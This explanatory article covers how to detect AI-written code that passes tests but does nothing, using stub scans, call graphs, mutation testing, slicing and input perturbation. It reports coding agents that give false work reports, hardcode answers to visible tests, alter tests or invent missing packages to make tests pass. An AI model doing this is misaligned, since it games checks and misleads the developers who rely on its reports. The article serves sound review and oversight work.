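# Detecting AI-written code that looks finished but does nothing, with mutation testing and program analysis

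## What hollow code is and why ordinary checks pass it

Hollow code is code that passes surface checks but does not do what its name, documentation or specification describes. Surface checks are those that most software projects run automatically: whether the code compiles, follows the style rules and passes the visible tests, and how many of its lines those tests run. A function called `validate_payment` that returns `True` for every payment can pass all four. Programmers have always written such functions, mostly as placeholders to fill in later. They matter more now that coding agents (language models that edit files and run programs in a loop to finish a software task) write so much code, because developers who give an agent a task often read its summary and the test results instead of the code.

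*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of long programming tasks, argues that once agents produce more code than any developer can review, oversight is reduced to the automated test suite. It warns of "hollow artifacts", and the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) writes of "logically hollow tests". Neither is a settled technical term, but both refer to the gap between code passing its tests and actually working.

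Two kinds of technique can help find hollow code that ordinary checks pass. Program analysis looks for code that cannot affect any result. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. If no test fails after a change, one possible reason is that the original code did nothing.

In one real case of hollow code that looked finished, a user asked a coding agent to repair a database's start-up because the program kept reporting missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every chunk of database commands that began with a comment, and every chunk did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful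 Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took this case from a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 work reports sampled at random from the same collection. Because a report can misdescribe good work, this figure doesn't estimate how common hollow code is, but it does make the agent's own summary a poor substitute for checking the code.

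### Five forms

The simplest form of hollow code is the stub, a function whose body is empty, is a placeholder, or returns a constant. *Decalage* (2026), a study of small language models, found that more than a quarter of the functions the models generated were stubs. Some only printed a message, and others had a comment containing "in a real implementation" in place of the logic.

Code can also have a full body and ignore its inputs. A parameter is unused if the body never reads it, and dead if it cannot change the function's result or effects, even if the body reads it. For example, a pricing function that multiplies the customer's discount by zero before subtracting it reads the discount but still charges every customer full price.

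Sometimes the code is complete and correct, but nothing calls it. An agent might write a sound permission check and never connect it to the login page. Tests that call the check directly won't reveal this, and they make its lines count as tested. Unused code isn't suspicious in itself, though. *DCE-LLM* (2025) found dead code, which also includes statements that can never run, in over 45% of the Java code in CodeNet, a public dataset from 2021. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the specification required the uncalled function.

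A program with memorised answers passes the visible tests because it stores the right results for their inputs. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme example, a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of test inputs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) lists hardcoded answers and altered tests as typical examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used for reward without doing the intended task.

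A test can be as hollow as the function it calls. It may contain no assertion (the statement that makes a test fail if a condition is false), or an assertion that almost any result satisfies. It may replace the code under test with a stand-in and then check the stand-in. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) uses the term "paper tests" for tests with fabricated inputs or dummy functions that seem to meet the acceptance criteria. A less obvious case is a test whose expected value came from running the code. Such a test checks that the output stays the same, without checking it against the specification.

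### Bugs, hollow code and deception

A sorting function with an ordinary bug may fail on an empty list but sort every other list correctly, while a hollow one returns every list unchanged. The distinction is not always clear. The database routine is a borderline case, because a common mistake in handling comments kept it from creating any tables. It still counts as hollow because the definition depends on what the code does, regardless of the cause.

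Finding an ordinary bug usually means finding the rare input that triggers it, but nearly any input can expose a stub or a function that ignores its inputs, provided that someone knows the right answer and compares it with the output. Code that memorises answers is the exception, because it gives correct results for exactly the inputs that are tested.

Checks can establish that code is hollow, but the finished code contains too little information to establish whether the agent was being deceptive. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour, defines deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent makes false or misleading statements or takes misleading actions to misrepresent the actual situation. What the agent says or does must conflict with either the information available to it or the real state of its environment. To decide whether a run was deceptive,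 the benchmark uses a judge model that sees the task and the full record of the agent's outputs and actions. A reviewer with only the code lacks that record. The same `return True` could be a placeholder that the agent openly announced, a misreading of the task, or an attempt to get past a test. In the database case, the agent found the fault only when it re-examined its routine after the user's challenge, which fits an honest mistake at least as well as a lie.

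### A function that always returns 5

Suppose a shop's specification reads as follows. Shipping costs 5, plus the parcel's weight in kilograms for each full 100 km, and express delivery doubles the total. An agent delivers this function and two tests:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, distance_km, express=False):
    cost = 5
    for _ in range(distance_km // 100):
        cost += 0 * weight_kg
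    return cost

# Test 1
assert shipping_cost(1, 200) == 5

# Test 2
assert shipping_cost(3, 500, True) > 0
```

The function returns 5 for every whole-number weight and distance, express or not. (A fractional distance makes Python's `range` raise an error.) It starts from 5 and loops once per full 100 km, adding zero times the weight each time. On a quick reading this looks right because the loop seems to add a charge based on weight. For a 1 kg parcel over 200 km, the loop runs twice and adds 0 each time, so the function returns 5 where the specification gives 5 + 1 × 2 = 7. For a 3 kg express parcel over 500 km, it again returns 5, where the specification gives 2 × (5 + 3 × 5) = 40. In the terms above, `express` is an unused parameter, while `weight_kg` and `distance_km` are dead parameters that the body reads.

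Both tests pass. They are unit tests, meaning that each calls one small piece of the program with chosen inputs and checks what it returns. A test's oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right; in Test 1 it is the expected value 5. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of distinguishing the desired, correct behaviour for an input from potentially incorrect behaviour. A program can generate thousands of inputs, but checking the outputs still requires an oracle. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a review of the field, requires an oracle to capture the code's intended design, not just its actual behaviour.

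The 5 in Test 1 fails that requirement because the agent copied it from the function's output, a known weakness of tests written by language models. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which generated oracles tended to record a program's actual behaviour. Tests generated from faulty code also inherited its faults, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14% on benchmarks of single functions. The defect in Test 2 is that its oracle accepts any positive number, so the test would pass for 5, the correct 40 or a million.

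Coverage is the share of lines or branches that run during the tests, whether or not any test checks a result. coverage.py, a widely used tool for Python, records which lines ran and compares them with the lines that could have run. It can also record branches, the places where a line has more than one possible next line. The total includes each line and each branch destination, according to coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement*. The shipping function has five lines, and its `for` line has two destinations, the loop body and the `return`. Test 1 alone runs all five lines and reaches both destinations, so coverage is seven out of seven, or 100%. If someone deleted both assertions and kept the two calls, it would still be 100%.

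Coverage also doesn't detect missing code. The specification requires doubling for express delivery, but the function has no line that does this. Coverage counts only lines that exist, so the missing line doesn't lower the percentage. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of a program that calls a function with three possible return codes but handles only two of them. Tests that produce those two codes give 100% coverage. A test for the third return code exposes the bug but leaves coverage unchanged.

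These limits were tolerable as long as developers who wrote tests usually wanted to know the results. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, observes that a model asked to test its own code tends to test the expected path and write weak assertions, so the tests reach full coverage but can detect hardly any faults. Between April and November 2026, Thoughtworks moved mutation testing from "Trial" to "Adopt" in its Technology Radar, a regular review of software practices, arguing that superficial AI-written tests make coverage easy to inflate.

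Compilers, type checkers and style checkers use static analysis, which examines code without running it. Most of them would report nothing about the shipping function because it is tidy, legal Python. A rule against unused parameters would flag `express` but not `weight_kg`, which the function body reads. To find that the weight has no effect, a tool has to follow the value through the multiplication and work out that the product is always zero.

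### Mutation testing measures the tests

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change. A tool produces mutants by applying fixed rules called mutation operators, a common one being to change `x == y` to `x != y`. The tool then runs the tests on each mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

Some mutants survive every possible test because they behave like the original code on every input. These are called equivalent mutants. For example, suppose a function returns `a` if `a > b` and otherwise returns `b`. Changing `>` to `>=` affects only the case where the two numbers are equal, and then the result is the same either way. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so tools can only recognise some of these mutants. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu,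 Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the share of equivalent mutants in real development between 4% and 39%.

The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by a total, but papers differ on which total to use. Shu and colleagues divide by the number of non-equivalent mutants, as does *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021). *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods* (2022) divides by all the mutants the tool generated, including those in code that no test reached. If a tool generates 100 mutants, of which 10 are equivalent, and the tests kill 70, the score is 78% of non-equivalent mutants but 70% of all mutants. Up to 39% of mutants can be equivalent, which can make the difference much larger, so a score is hard to interpret without its denominator.

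*Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) sets out four conditions for a test to reveal a fault. The test must reach the faulty code, the fault must corrupt the program's state, the corruption must carry through to the output, and the test must assert something about that output. Coverage measures only the first condition. Mutation testing has the advantage because a killed mutant is evidence that all four held for one particular change.

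Still, what the score measures is the tests. Turning it into a judgement about the code takes a further inference, and the early theory was explicit about what that inference rests on. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, consider a program P, the function f that its specification intends, a set D of test inputs, and a set of programs "close" to P. The program passes their mutant test under two conditions:

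1. For every input x in D, P(x) = f(x).
2. Every program Q close to P either computes the same function as P or gives a different output from P on some input in D.

If a program passes the tests, Budd and colleagues conclude that it is either correct or "pathological". Their competent programmer hypothesis assumes that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to correct, and therefore not pathological. Papadakis and colleagues report some support for this assumption in a study of real defects, where a typical fix changed three or four tokens (single symbols or words of code).

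Hollow code can fail both conditions of this argument. The shipping function fails the first, since P(1, 200) is 5 and f(1, 200) is 7. A mutation tool can't detect this, because it starts from tests that pass on the original program and checks which changes make them fail. In the process Papadakis and colleagues describe, a person judges whether the outputs are right in a separate step after the score. A stub fails the closeness condition because its whole body is missing, which leaves it far more than three or four tokens from correct. The shipping function meets that condition only in part. Deleting `0 *` repairs the loop, but the express rule needs new code, and the standard operators change existing code without adding missing features.

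So a high mutation score does not show that a program does what it should. Test 1 kills every mutant that returns something other than 5 for a 1 kg parcel over 200 km, including any that returns the correct answer, 7. A surviving mutant does not prove that code is hollow, either. The tests may be too weak to detect a real change in behaviour, or the mutant may be equivalent for a harmless reason, as with `>` and `>=`. It may also be equivalent because the original line had no effect to change, in which case the line is hollow. Testers usually treat equivalent mutants as noise and try to filter them out, but a reviewer looking for hollow code has to find out why each change made no difference.

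### Which check can find which form

Five checks examine more than the code's appearance, and their requirements differ. A scan for stubs and unused code reads the source without running it. A parameter check determines whether changing an input can change the result. Body removal, or extreme mutation, replaces a whole function body with nothing or with a constant and reruns the tests. A function is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but none fail when its body is removed. Ordinary mutation testing makes the small changes described above. Held-out tests cover the same specification but are kept from the model, and they require an independent source of correct answers.

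In the table, "yes" means that a check can in principle expose the form, given a good tool and, for held-out tests, inputs that exercise the missing behaviour. Memorised answers have only one "yes" because they depend on their inputs, and removing or changing them makes the visible tests fail, as with real code.

| Form | Scan for stubs and unused code | Parameter check | Body removal | Mutation testing | Held-out tests |
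|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Yes | Yes, if it has parameters | Yes, if a test runs it | In part: little code to change | Yes |
| Code that ignores its inputs | In part: unused parameters only | Yes | In part: not if a test fixes the constant output | Yes | Yes |
| Code that nothing calls | Yes | No | In part: not if a test calls it directly | In part: not if a test calls it directly | In part: only if a required feature is missing as a result |
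| Memorised answers | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tests that check nothing | In part: missing assertions | No | In part: not expected values copied from the output | In part: not expected values copied from the output | In part: only if the code is wrong as well |

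## Scanning for stubs and for code that nothing uses

The quickest check is a scan of the source code, which needs no tests. *antislop*, a free scanner for unfinished AI-written code, scans 50,000 lines in about 0.4 seconds, according to its maker. Such scans look for functions whose bodies do nothing and functions that the rest of the program never calls. They miss code that the program calls and that appears to do something, such as the shipping function.

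### Stubs in the syntax tree

A text search can find the word TODO, but it can't tell where a function begins and ends. Most scanners therefore parse the source into a syntax tree, a nested structure with a node for each function, statement and expression. Suppose an agent delivers these two functions:

```python
def validate_payment(payment):
    """Check the card number and the amount."""
    # TODO: call the payment provider
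    return True

def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.insert(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return True
```

In the tree, `validate_payment` is a function node whose body contains a description and a `return`. The scanner ignores the description, finds that the only remaining statement returns a constant, and reports a stub. Similar rules cover empty bodies, bodies that only raise a "not implemented" error, and Python's two do-nothing statements, `pass` and `...`. Python's parser discards comments, so a scanner built on it has to search the source text separately for the TODO comment.

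The second function does some work, but if the database rejects the order, the `except` branch discards the error and the function still returns `True`. In the tree, this is an error handler that contains only `pass`. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of 302,579 AI-authored commits (saved sets of changes), traced 484,366 code problems to them. Broad exception handling, which catches nearly every kind of error at once, accounted for 41,374 of these, or 8.5%. Some of those handlers may log the error or pass it on instead of discarding it.

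Many functions are empty for good reason. An abstract method, for example, has no code of its own because every subclass must supply its own version. Returning a constant can also be correct. In a tree structure, `is_leaf` should return `True` for every leaf. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, give a rough baseline from a sample of public Python files on GitHub. Of 23,617 documented functions, 3.1% had a body that was only `pass` or a "not implemented" error. The share was 12.6% in files that contained another such function and 0.4% in other files, as one would expect if many belong to abstract classes. None of the 23,617 opened with a placeholder comment such as "Your code here", so such a comment is a stronger warning than an empty body.

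A scanner can exempt methods marked as abstract. The reviewer then has to check that some subclass gives each one a working implementation, because without one the method does nothing, like any other stub.

### How often models write stubs

The most detailed figures come from small models. Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Décalage*, had four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters write C++ from 166 sections of public requirements documents. Each model planned up to five functions per section and then wrote them one at a time. It did this once with a general prompt and once with a prompt asking for secure code. A program sorted the resulting 5,145 functions into five classes:

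| Class | What the body contains | Counted as a stub |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No statements, or no body at all | Yes |
| Output or trivial | Only printing, constant returns or bare declarations | Yes |
| Placeholder | Wording such as "in a real implementation", "simulate" or "TODO" | Yes |
| Minimal | A few statements, with no branches or loops | No |
| Logic | Branches or loops, or at least three non-trivial statements | No |

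Stubs made up 27.8% of the functions under the general prompt and 28.5% under the secure one. Functions with empty bodies alone made up 18.2% of the total. OpenCoder, the worst of the four models, wrote stubs for 40.9% and 49.2% of its functions under the two prompts, respectively. One model was asked for a function to validate a website's HTML. It wrote four steps of reasoning about parsing and harmful content and named libraries to use, but the function body contained only comments and `return true`.

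The rules misclassify some functions. Two people labelled 100 of the functions without seeing the program's results. Of the 60 that the program had marked as stubs, one annotator also labelled 39 as stubs and the other 49. The program missed few stubs, catching 91% of those one annotator found and 86% of those the other found. The sample had 20 functions from each class, whereas empty bodies made up about two thirds of the stubs in the full set, so the error rates in the full set may differ. Such rules would also miss the shipping function in the table, which would count as logic because it contains a loop.

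Mahmud and colleagues suspect that the models left functions blank because requirements documents don't describe the data structures that the code needs, but they did not test this. For three of the models, two rounds of asking for repairs cut the share of stubs and missing functions from 28.1% to 16.5% under the general prompt. Even then, fewer than a fifth of the sections compiled and had no stubs.

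Other code in the file can also lead a model to write a stub. Zhang and colleagues gave 24 open models the opening of a function to complete. When the function above it was unfinished, 20 of the models left the new one unfinished too in at least 96% of tasks, usually by copying the placeholder. When the function above was finished, all but one model did this in fewer than 8% of tasks. A forgotten stub can therefore spread when a programmer uses autocompletion in the same file. The effect disappeared when the models answered freely in a chat format, so we can learn little about coding agents from stub rates measured by completion.

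No published study appears to give a comparable stub rate for frontier models. The closest, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), measures redundancy instead. In it, 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, extended their own programs in stages. A search for duplicates and 137 syntax-tree rules for wasteful code flagged 44% of the lines on average, against 19% in 473 open-source Python repositories. Wasteful or duplicated code can still work, so the 44% is not a rate of hollow functions.

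More capable models write stand-ins when a task leaves them no honest way to pass. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, agents had to make a project's tests pass but could not obtain a package it required. Without countermeasures, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-Plus each got the tests to pass in 16 of 16 runs, which was possible only by inventing the package or changing the tests. Because these tasks were impossible to complete honestly, the rate in ordinary work may be quite different. In some runs of a related experiment, the agent installed its invented package like any other dependency, so a scan limited to the project's own files might miss it.

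### Code that no entry point reaches

A stub scan can examine one function at a time, but finding unused code requires analyzing the whole program. A tool usually does this by building a call graph, which has a point for every function and an arrow from each function to those it calls. The tool starts at the entry points, where execution can begin, such as the main program or the code that answers a web request. It then follows the arrows and marks every function it reaches. Any function left unmarked may be unused.

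The permission check that isn't connected to the login page would be left unmarked, unless the tests count as entry points and one of them calls it. A reviewer looking for disconnected features should therefore leave the tests out of the entry points.

Vulture, a free tool for Python, lists the names a program defines and the names it uses, then reports any that appear only in the first list. This is quick, but it misses two unused functions that call each other, because each call counts as a use.

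Both methods can be wrong about code that uses dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses which function to call while it is running. A line such as `getattr(handlers, "on_" + event)()` can call `on_refund` even though that name appears in no call, so the tool reports working code as unused. Tools can also miss unused code. The call `shape.area()` might run the `area` method of any shape class, so a conservative tool treats all of those methods as called, including the ones that never run.

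Frameworks cause similar false alarms. A web framework calls functions that the programmer has registered with it, and no line of the application calls them. A separate tool runs database migrations, which are scripts that each change the structure of a database once, from a folder, so nothing imports them. Scanners usually need a list of such exceptions for each framework.

### Student projects with a 100,000-line target

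Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, tested checks of this kind on code that agents had written under an unusual incentive. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. Three pairs reached the target, and all three had padded their projects with generated code that the application never uses:

- DeliveryFast had 137,733 lines, of which 742 were the actual application. A script had written seven files with 3,999 functions each, all returning a piece of web page that nothing requested.
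- Trim had 201,848 lines, and 97% of them were 13 files of generated tests and the script that wrote them. The tests imported nothing from the application and made assertions such as `179 <= 1000`.
- UmbraTrail had 196,302 lines. Of these, 57,040 were in 920 game-content files that the game never loads, and another 10,810 were in the scripts that generated them. The remaining 128,000 or so would have met the target without the padding.

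A rule against constant returns might have caught DeliveryFast's functions, but neither a stub scan nor a search for unreachable code would flag Trim's tests, because they have bodies and the test runner calls them. They are detectable because they import no application code.

After noticing files that repeated the same few lines thousands of times, Pinto and colleagues ran automatic checks on all 18 repositories and inspected every candidate by hand. The checks flagged code files that no entry point reached through imports in 17 projects, tests that imported no application code in 11, and scripts that generated source files in 6. The inspection confirmed none of the flags outside the three padded projects.

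They give familiar reasons. Some files were framework entry points or database migrations, so nothing imported them. Some tests sent web requests to the running application and didn't need to import its code. They give no specific reason for rejecting the generator scripts, but scripts that write source files are common in ordinary projects.

At most 3 of the 17 projects with supposedly unreachable files had a real problem of this kind. Automatically blocking every such change would mostly block good code. Manual inspection was practical here because the padding was so large, and the commit history often confirmed it. One DeliveryFast commit message contained the phrase "generates volumetric code to reach the cloc target" (cloc is the program that counted the lines). A single disconnected function in an otherwise sound project would be much harder to tell from a false alarm.

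These students had a reason to inflate their code, so their projects don't show how much unneeded code agents add in normal work. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, followed 12,343 functions that agents had added in proposed changes that Python projects later accepted. Developers deleted 2.6% of the functions before accepting the changes, and 9.9% of those in proposals they revised. Deletion is a loose measure of unneeded code, since developers also remove working code when plans change, and unneeded code can survive review.

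In the same study, GPT-4o, by now an old model, predicted from each function's source whether developers would delete it. It identified 2.6% of the deleted functions. In one case, it predicted that developers would keep a function because the code was readable and well named. Tidiness has little to do with whether a program needs a function. A call graph shows what calls the function, which the function's source alone does not.

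### Dead code planted on purpose

Code inside a function that the program calls may also never run. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, planted such code in programs to imitate an attack on the training data of language models. One example was a loop that runs only while `random()` exceeds 68, which never happens because `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1. Another loop was set to repeat zero times.

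Vulture and Pylint, a widely used Python style checker, both scored 0.00 on each of four kinds of planted code. Both tools look mainly for names that nothing uses, but finding the planted loops requires working out that a condition can never hold. Pylint did flag one snippet, but only because the snippet raised too general an error.

The alternative that Tsai and colleagues propose, DEPA, uses a language model to measure how surprising each line is in its context, then marks lines that are far more surprising than the rest of the file. On the same four kinds of code, it located the planted lines with an accuracy of 0.90 to 0.98. It was much worse at deciding which programs had been tampered with, with an average F1 score of 0.28. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Only 5% of the programs contained planted code, so flagging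 every program would have scored about 0.10. A reviewer who doesn't know in advance where the dead code is would get mostly false alarms.

*DCE-LLM* treats unused code and unreachable code as separate problems. It collects 62 patterns of unreachable code, such as a test for whether a number is negative just after a line that guarantees it is positive. IntelliJ IDEA, a leading Java editor, detected 18 of them. The paper's own system first uses a small model to predict whether a program contains dead code. It then removes each line in turn, or masks it if it is a condition. If this makes the model less confident that the program contains dead code, the system flags the line, and a larger model makes the final decision and explains it. The system found 96% of the unreachable samples, while ordinary editors found 6%. Of the system's reports, 97% were correct. Its training data excluded 30 of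 the patterns, so it had not simply memorised them.

*DCE-LLM* had an F1 score of 0.94 for unused code. The correct answers came from Vulture and IntelliJ IDEA, so the score measures agreement with existing tools and can't show that the system finds what they miss. The small model reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and works on single lines, so it cannot establish that a whole function has no caller elsewhere in a project. *DCE-LLM* therefore adds only the detection of impossible conditions. The shipping function's `cost += 0 * weight_kg` would still fall outside its two categories, because the line runs and the function returns the result.

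### Scanners made for AI-written code

Several free tools now package these rules for AI-written code, often under the name "slop". *antislop* combines text patterns with syntax trees in most of the languages it supports. Its default setting reports stubs and placeholder comments, and a broader one also reports phrases such as "for now" and "should work". The maker's promise of "Zero false positives" for the default setting can hold only if every TODO and every empty function counts as a fault, even those a programmer left on purpose.

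*AI-SLOP Detector* checks code for 27 patterns, including constant returns, empty error handlers and imports of packages that don't exist. It also rates each file on four measures: the share of lines that contain logic, the amount of jargon, the share of imports that the code uses, and the number of critical findings. It combines these measures into a score from 0 to 100, where a score below 30 counts as clean.

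A total like this can hide a serious finding. Under the published formula, one critical finding in an otherwise perfect file adds about 5 points, plus a separate penalty for the pattern. If that penalty is small, a file whose only payment check is a stub could still rate as clean. The individual findings are more useful to a reviewer than the score. According to the documentation, a low score does not guarantee complete or safe code.

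The tool can also adjust its weights based on a project's history. It records an improvement when a developer commits a fix for something it flagged, and a possible false alarm when the developer ignores the flag. If a team never reads the reports, the tool would therefore record even correct warnings as possible false alarms.

Neither tool's main documentation gives error rates on human-labelled code, and no independent measurement of either tool seems to exist. As the closest substitute, Mahmud and colleagues checked by hand the results of similar rules on C++ code from small models. Between a fifth and a third of the reported stubs were false alarms, depending on the annotator.

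## Finding parameters that do not affect the result

A scan for stubs and unused code finds nothing wrong with the shipping function, so the next step is to check its parameters. Here is its code again:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, distance_km, express=False):
    cost = 5
    for _ in range(distance_km // 100):
        cost += 0 * weight_kg
    return cost
```

A linter, which checks source code against a list of rules, can report parameters that a function never reads. Data-flow analysis can report parameters whose values never reach the result. Both find only `express`. A reviewer can find that the weight and distance also have no effect by running the function many times, changing one input at a time.

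### What linters report

A rule against unused parameters checks whether a function's body reads each of its parameters. Such rules exist for most languages. Pylint's *unused-argument / W0613* gives the example of a function that receives the coordinates `x` and `y` but prints `x` twice. Ruff, another Python linter, has an equivalent rule, and Astral's *unused-function-argument (ARG001)* calls an unused argument "likely a mistake". The C compilers GCC and Clang offer the warning as `-Wunused-parameter`, but their common `-Wall` option does not enable it by itself.

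### How often AI-written code has unused parameters

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C and paired each with versions that three language models wrote from its description. They ran the same linters on every version. Their counts for Python and C work out to the following numbers of unused-parameter warnings per 100 functions:

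| Who wrote the code | Python | C |
|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python, gpt-oss-20B for C) | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 75 | 19 |

One function can have several unused parameters, so the 75 does not mean that three quarters of Qwen's functions had at least one. GPT-3.5's Python functions also had fewer parameters than the human-written ones (1.7 on average, against 2.3), so fewer could be unused.

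Improta and colleagues suspect that the models copy parameters from the description or the function's first line without using them in the body. The models also saw a short description and none of the surrounding project, so they may often have been unable to tell what a parameter was for, which a coding agent can usually look up.

These models are now old, but the same paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. Its code produced 933 warnings of all kinds, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the mix of warnings was similar. The paper doesn't report Claude's unused parameters separately, but a surplus as large as Qwen's would probably have changed the mix.

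In real projects, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found 24,357 unused arguments in AI-authored commits. They made up 8.8% of the Python problems, second only to broad exception handling. The study doesn't count functions, so it can't give a rate of unused arguments per function, and it has no human comparison. Two of its authors checked 99 reported problems of all kinds by hand, and 85.9% were real.

All these figures count parameters that the function body never reads. No published study appears to measure how often AI-written code reads a parameter that then has no effect, or how accurately any tool detects this. *DCE-LLM* reported its high accuracy for unused and unreachable code in general.

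### Tracing a parameter to the result

Sonar's *When linting is not enough* points out that linters don't represent how values move through a program. (Sonar sells a tool that does.) Data-flow analysis represents this with a graph that links each assignment to the places that use the value.

Program slicing, which the computer scientist Mark Weiser described in 1981, can use such a graph to find every statement that might affect a chosen value. It follows two kinds of link. A data dependence connects a statement to the assignments whose values it reads, and a control dependence connects it to the conditions and loops that determine whether it runs. For the shipping function, a slice that starts from the result works backwards as follows:

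1. `return cost` reads `cost`, which gets its value from `cost = 5` and from `cost += 0 * weight_kg`. Both lines join the slice.
2. The second of these lines reads `weight_kg`, so the weight joins too.
3. The loop controls how often that line runs. It reads `distance_km`, so the distance joins.
4. No line in the slice reads `express`, so `express` stays out.

Slicing therefore does not flag the weight or the distance. A chain of dependencies connects each to the result, even though multiplying by zero means that neither affects the result.

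Slicing does improve on the linter when code reads a parameter and then throws the value away. Suppose the agent had replaced the last line with these three:

```python
    total = cost * 2 if express else cost
    total = cost
    return total
```

The body now reads `express`, so the linter reports nothing. But the second assignment overwrites the first value before anything uses it. A slice from `return total` therefore leaves out both the first assignment and `express`.

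A chain can also run through many functions. Sonar describes tracing a security flaw in OpenAPI Generator, an open-source project, through 28 steps in several files. An analysis that covers one function at a time usually has to assume that any value passed to another function affects the result, so it does not flag parameters that the other function ignores.

Compilers can sometimes find more of these parameters because they simplify the code first. Many have an optimisation called dead-argument elimination, which removes a parameter from a function, and from every call to it, when the parameter has no effect. In a C version of the shipping function with whole-number weights, an optimising compiler can replace `0 * weight_kg` with 0 and delete the loop, which now adds nothing, leaving all three parameters unused.

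This works only where the compiler can prove that the result won't change. If the loop added `min(weight_kg, 0)` instead, it would still add nothing for any real parcel, but the compiler can't rule out negative weights. It also normally has to keep a multiplication by zero in standard floating-point arithmetic, where zero times infinity is not zero. Compilers also leave a function's parameters alone if code outside the current compilation might call the function.

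### A definition of a dead parameter

Let *f* be a function and *D* the set of valid inputs to it. An input *x* is one complete choice of values, such as 1 kg, 200 km and no express delivery. Parameter *i* is dead if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x′*) for all *x* and *x′* in *D* that differ only in parameter *i*.

Here *f*(*x*) includes the return value and any other effect that matters, such as an error or a change to a file. Whether a parameter is dead also depends on *D*. For example, `distance_km` is dead if *D* contains only whole-number distances, but not if *D* includes 250.5, because that value makes Python's `range` raise an error.

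If every parameter is dead and all combinations of values are valid, as in the shipping function, the function always produces the same result. Changing one parameter at a time can turn any input into any other, and none of these changes affects the result.

Computer security has a closely related property called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A program satisfies it if secret inputs cannot affect anything that an outsider can observe. A dead parameter meets the same condition if we treat it as the secret input and the function's result as what the outsider observes. Security engineers want noninterference to hold, whereas a reviewer hopes it fails for every parameter that should affect the result under the specification.

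When a security tool can't determine whether a secret reaches the output, it can treat the secret as if it does, and the worst outcome is a false alarm. But in a search for hollow code, treating a parameter this way means missing dead parameters. This is why slicing wrongly reports that `weight_kg` affects the result.

Self-composition, a more exact method from security research, combines two copies of a program into one. For the shipping function, both copies would receive the same distance and express setting but different weights. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, then looks for inputs that make the two results differ. If it proves that there are none, the weight does not affect the result. In practice, the analysis often has to limit how many times each loop runs, so the proof covers only inputs that stay within that limit.

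No tool can determine for every function whether a parameter affects the result. For any program P, we can write a function `g(x, n)` that runs P for `n` steps, then returns `x` if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If P finishes, `g` returns `x` for every large enough `n`, so `x` affects the result. Otherwise, `g` always returns 0 and `x` is dead. A perfect detector of dead parameters could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

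Particular cases can still be easy. There are only 60,060 combinations of a whole-number weight from 1 to 30 kg, a whole-number distance from 0 to 1,000 km, and express or standard delivery. A computer can run the shipping function on all of them and prove that every parameter is dead in that range.

### Changing one input at a time

When there are too many inputs to try them all, a reviewer can sample them. Each trial picks a random input, changes one parameter and compares the two results:

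```python
import random

def random_input():
    return {"weight_kg": random.randint(1, 30),
            "distance_km": random.randint(0, 499),
            "express": random.choice([True, False])}

def find_effect(f, name, trials=299):
    for _ in range(trials):
        x = random_input()
        y = dict(x)
        while y[name] == x[name]:
            y[name] = random_input()[name]
        if f(**x) != f(**y):
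            return x, y    # this pair proves an effect
    return None            # no effect found
```

For the hollow shipping function, `find_effect` returns `None` for all three parameters. Testing a correct version would soon reveal a change in price. For example, raising the weight of a standard parcel going 200 km from 1 kg to 2 kg should raise the price from 7 to 9.

This check needs no oracle because it only compares the function's outputs with each other. It doesn't verify that 7 is the right price, so a function that uses every input wrongly would pass.

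The other inputs must also vary between trials. Under the specification, the weight charge applies only per full 100 km, so even in a correct function, weight has no effect on a 50 km delivery. A reviewer who tried 1,000 weights at that distance alone would wrongly conclude that weight never affects the result.

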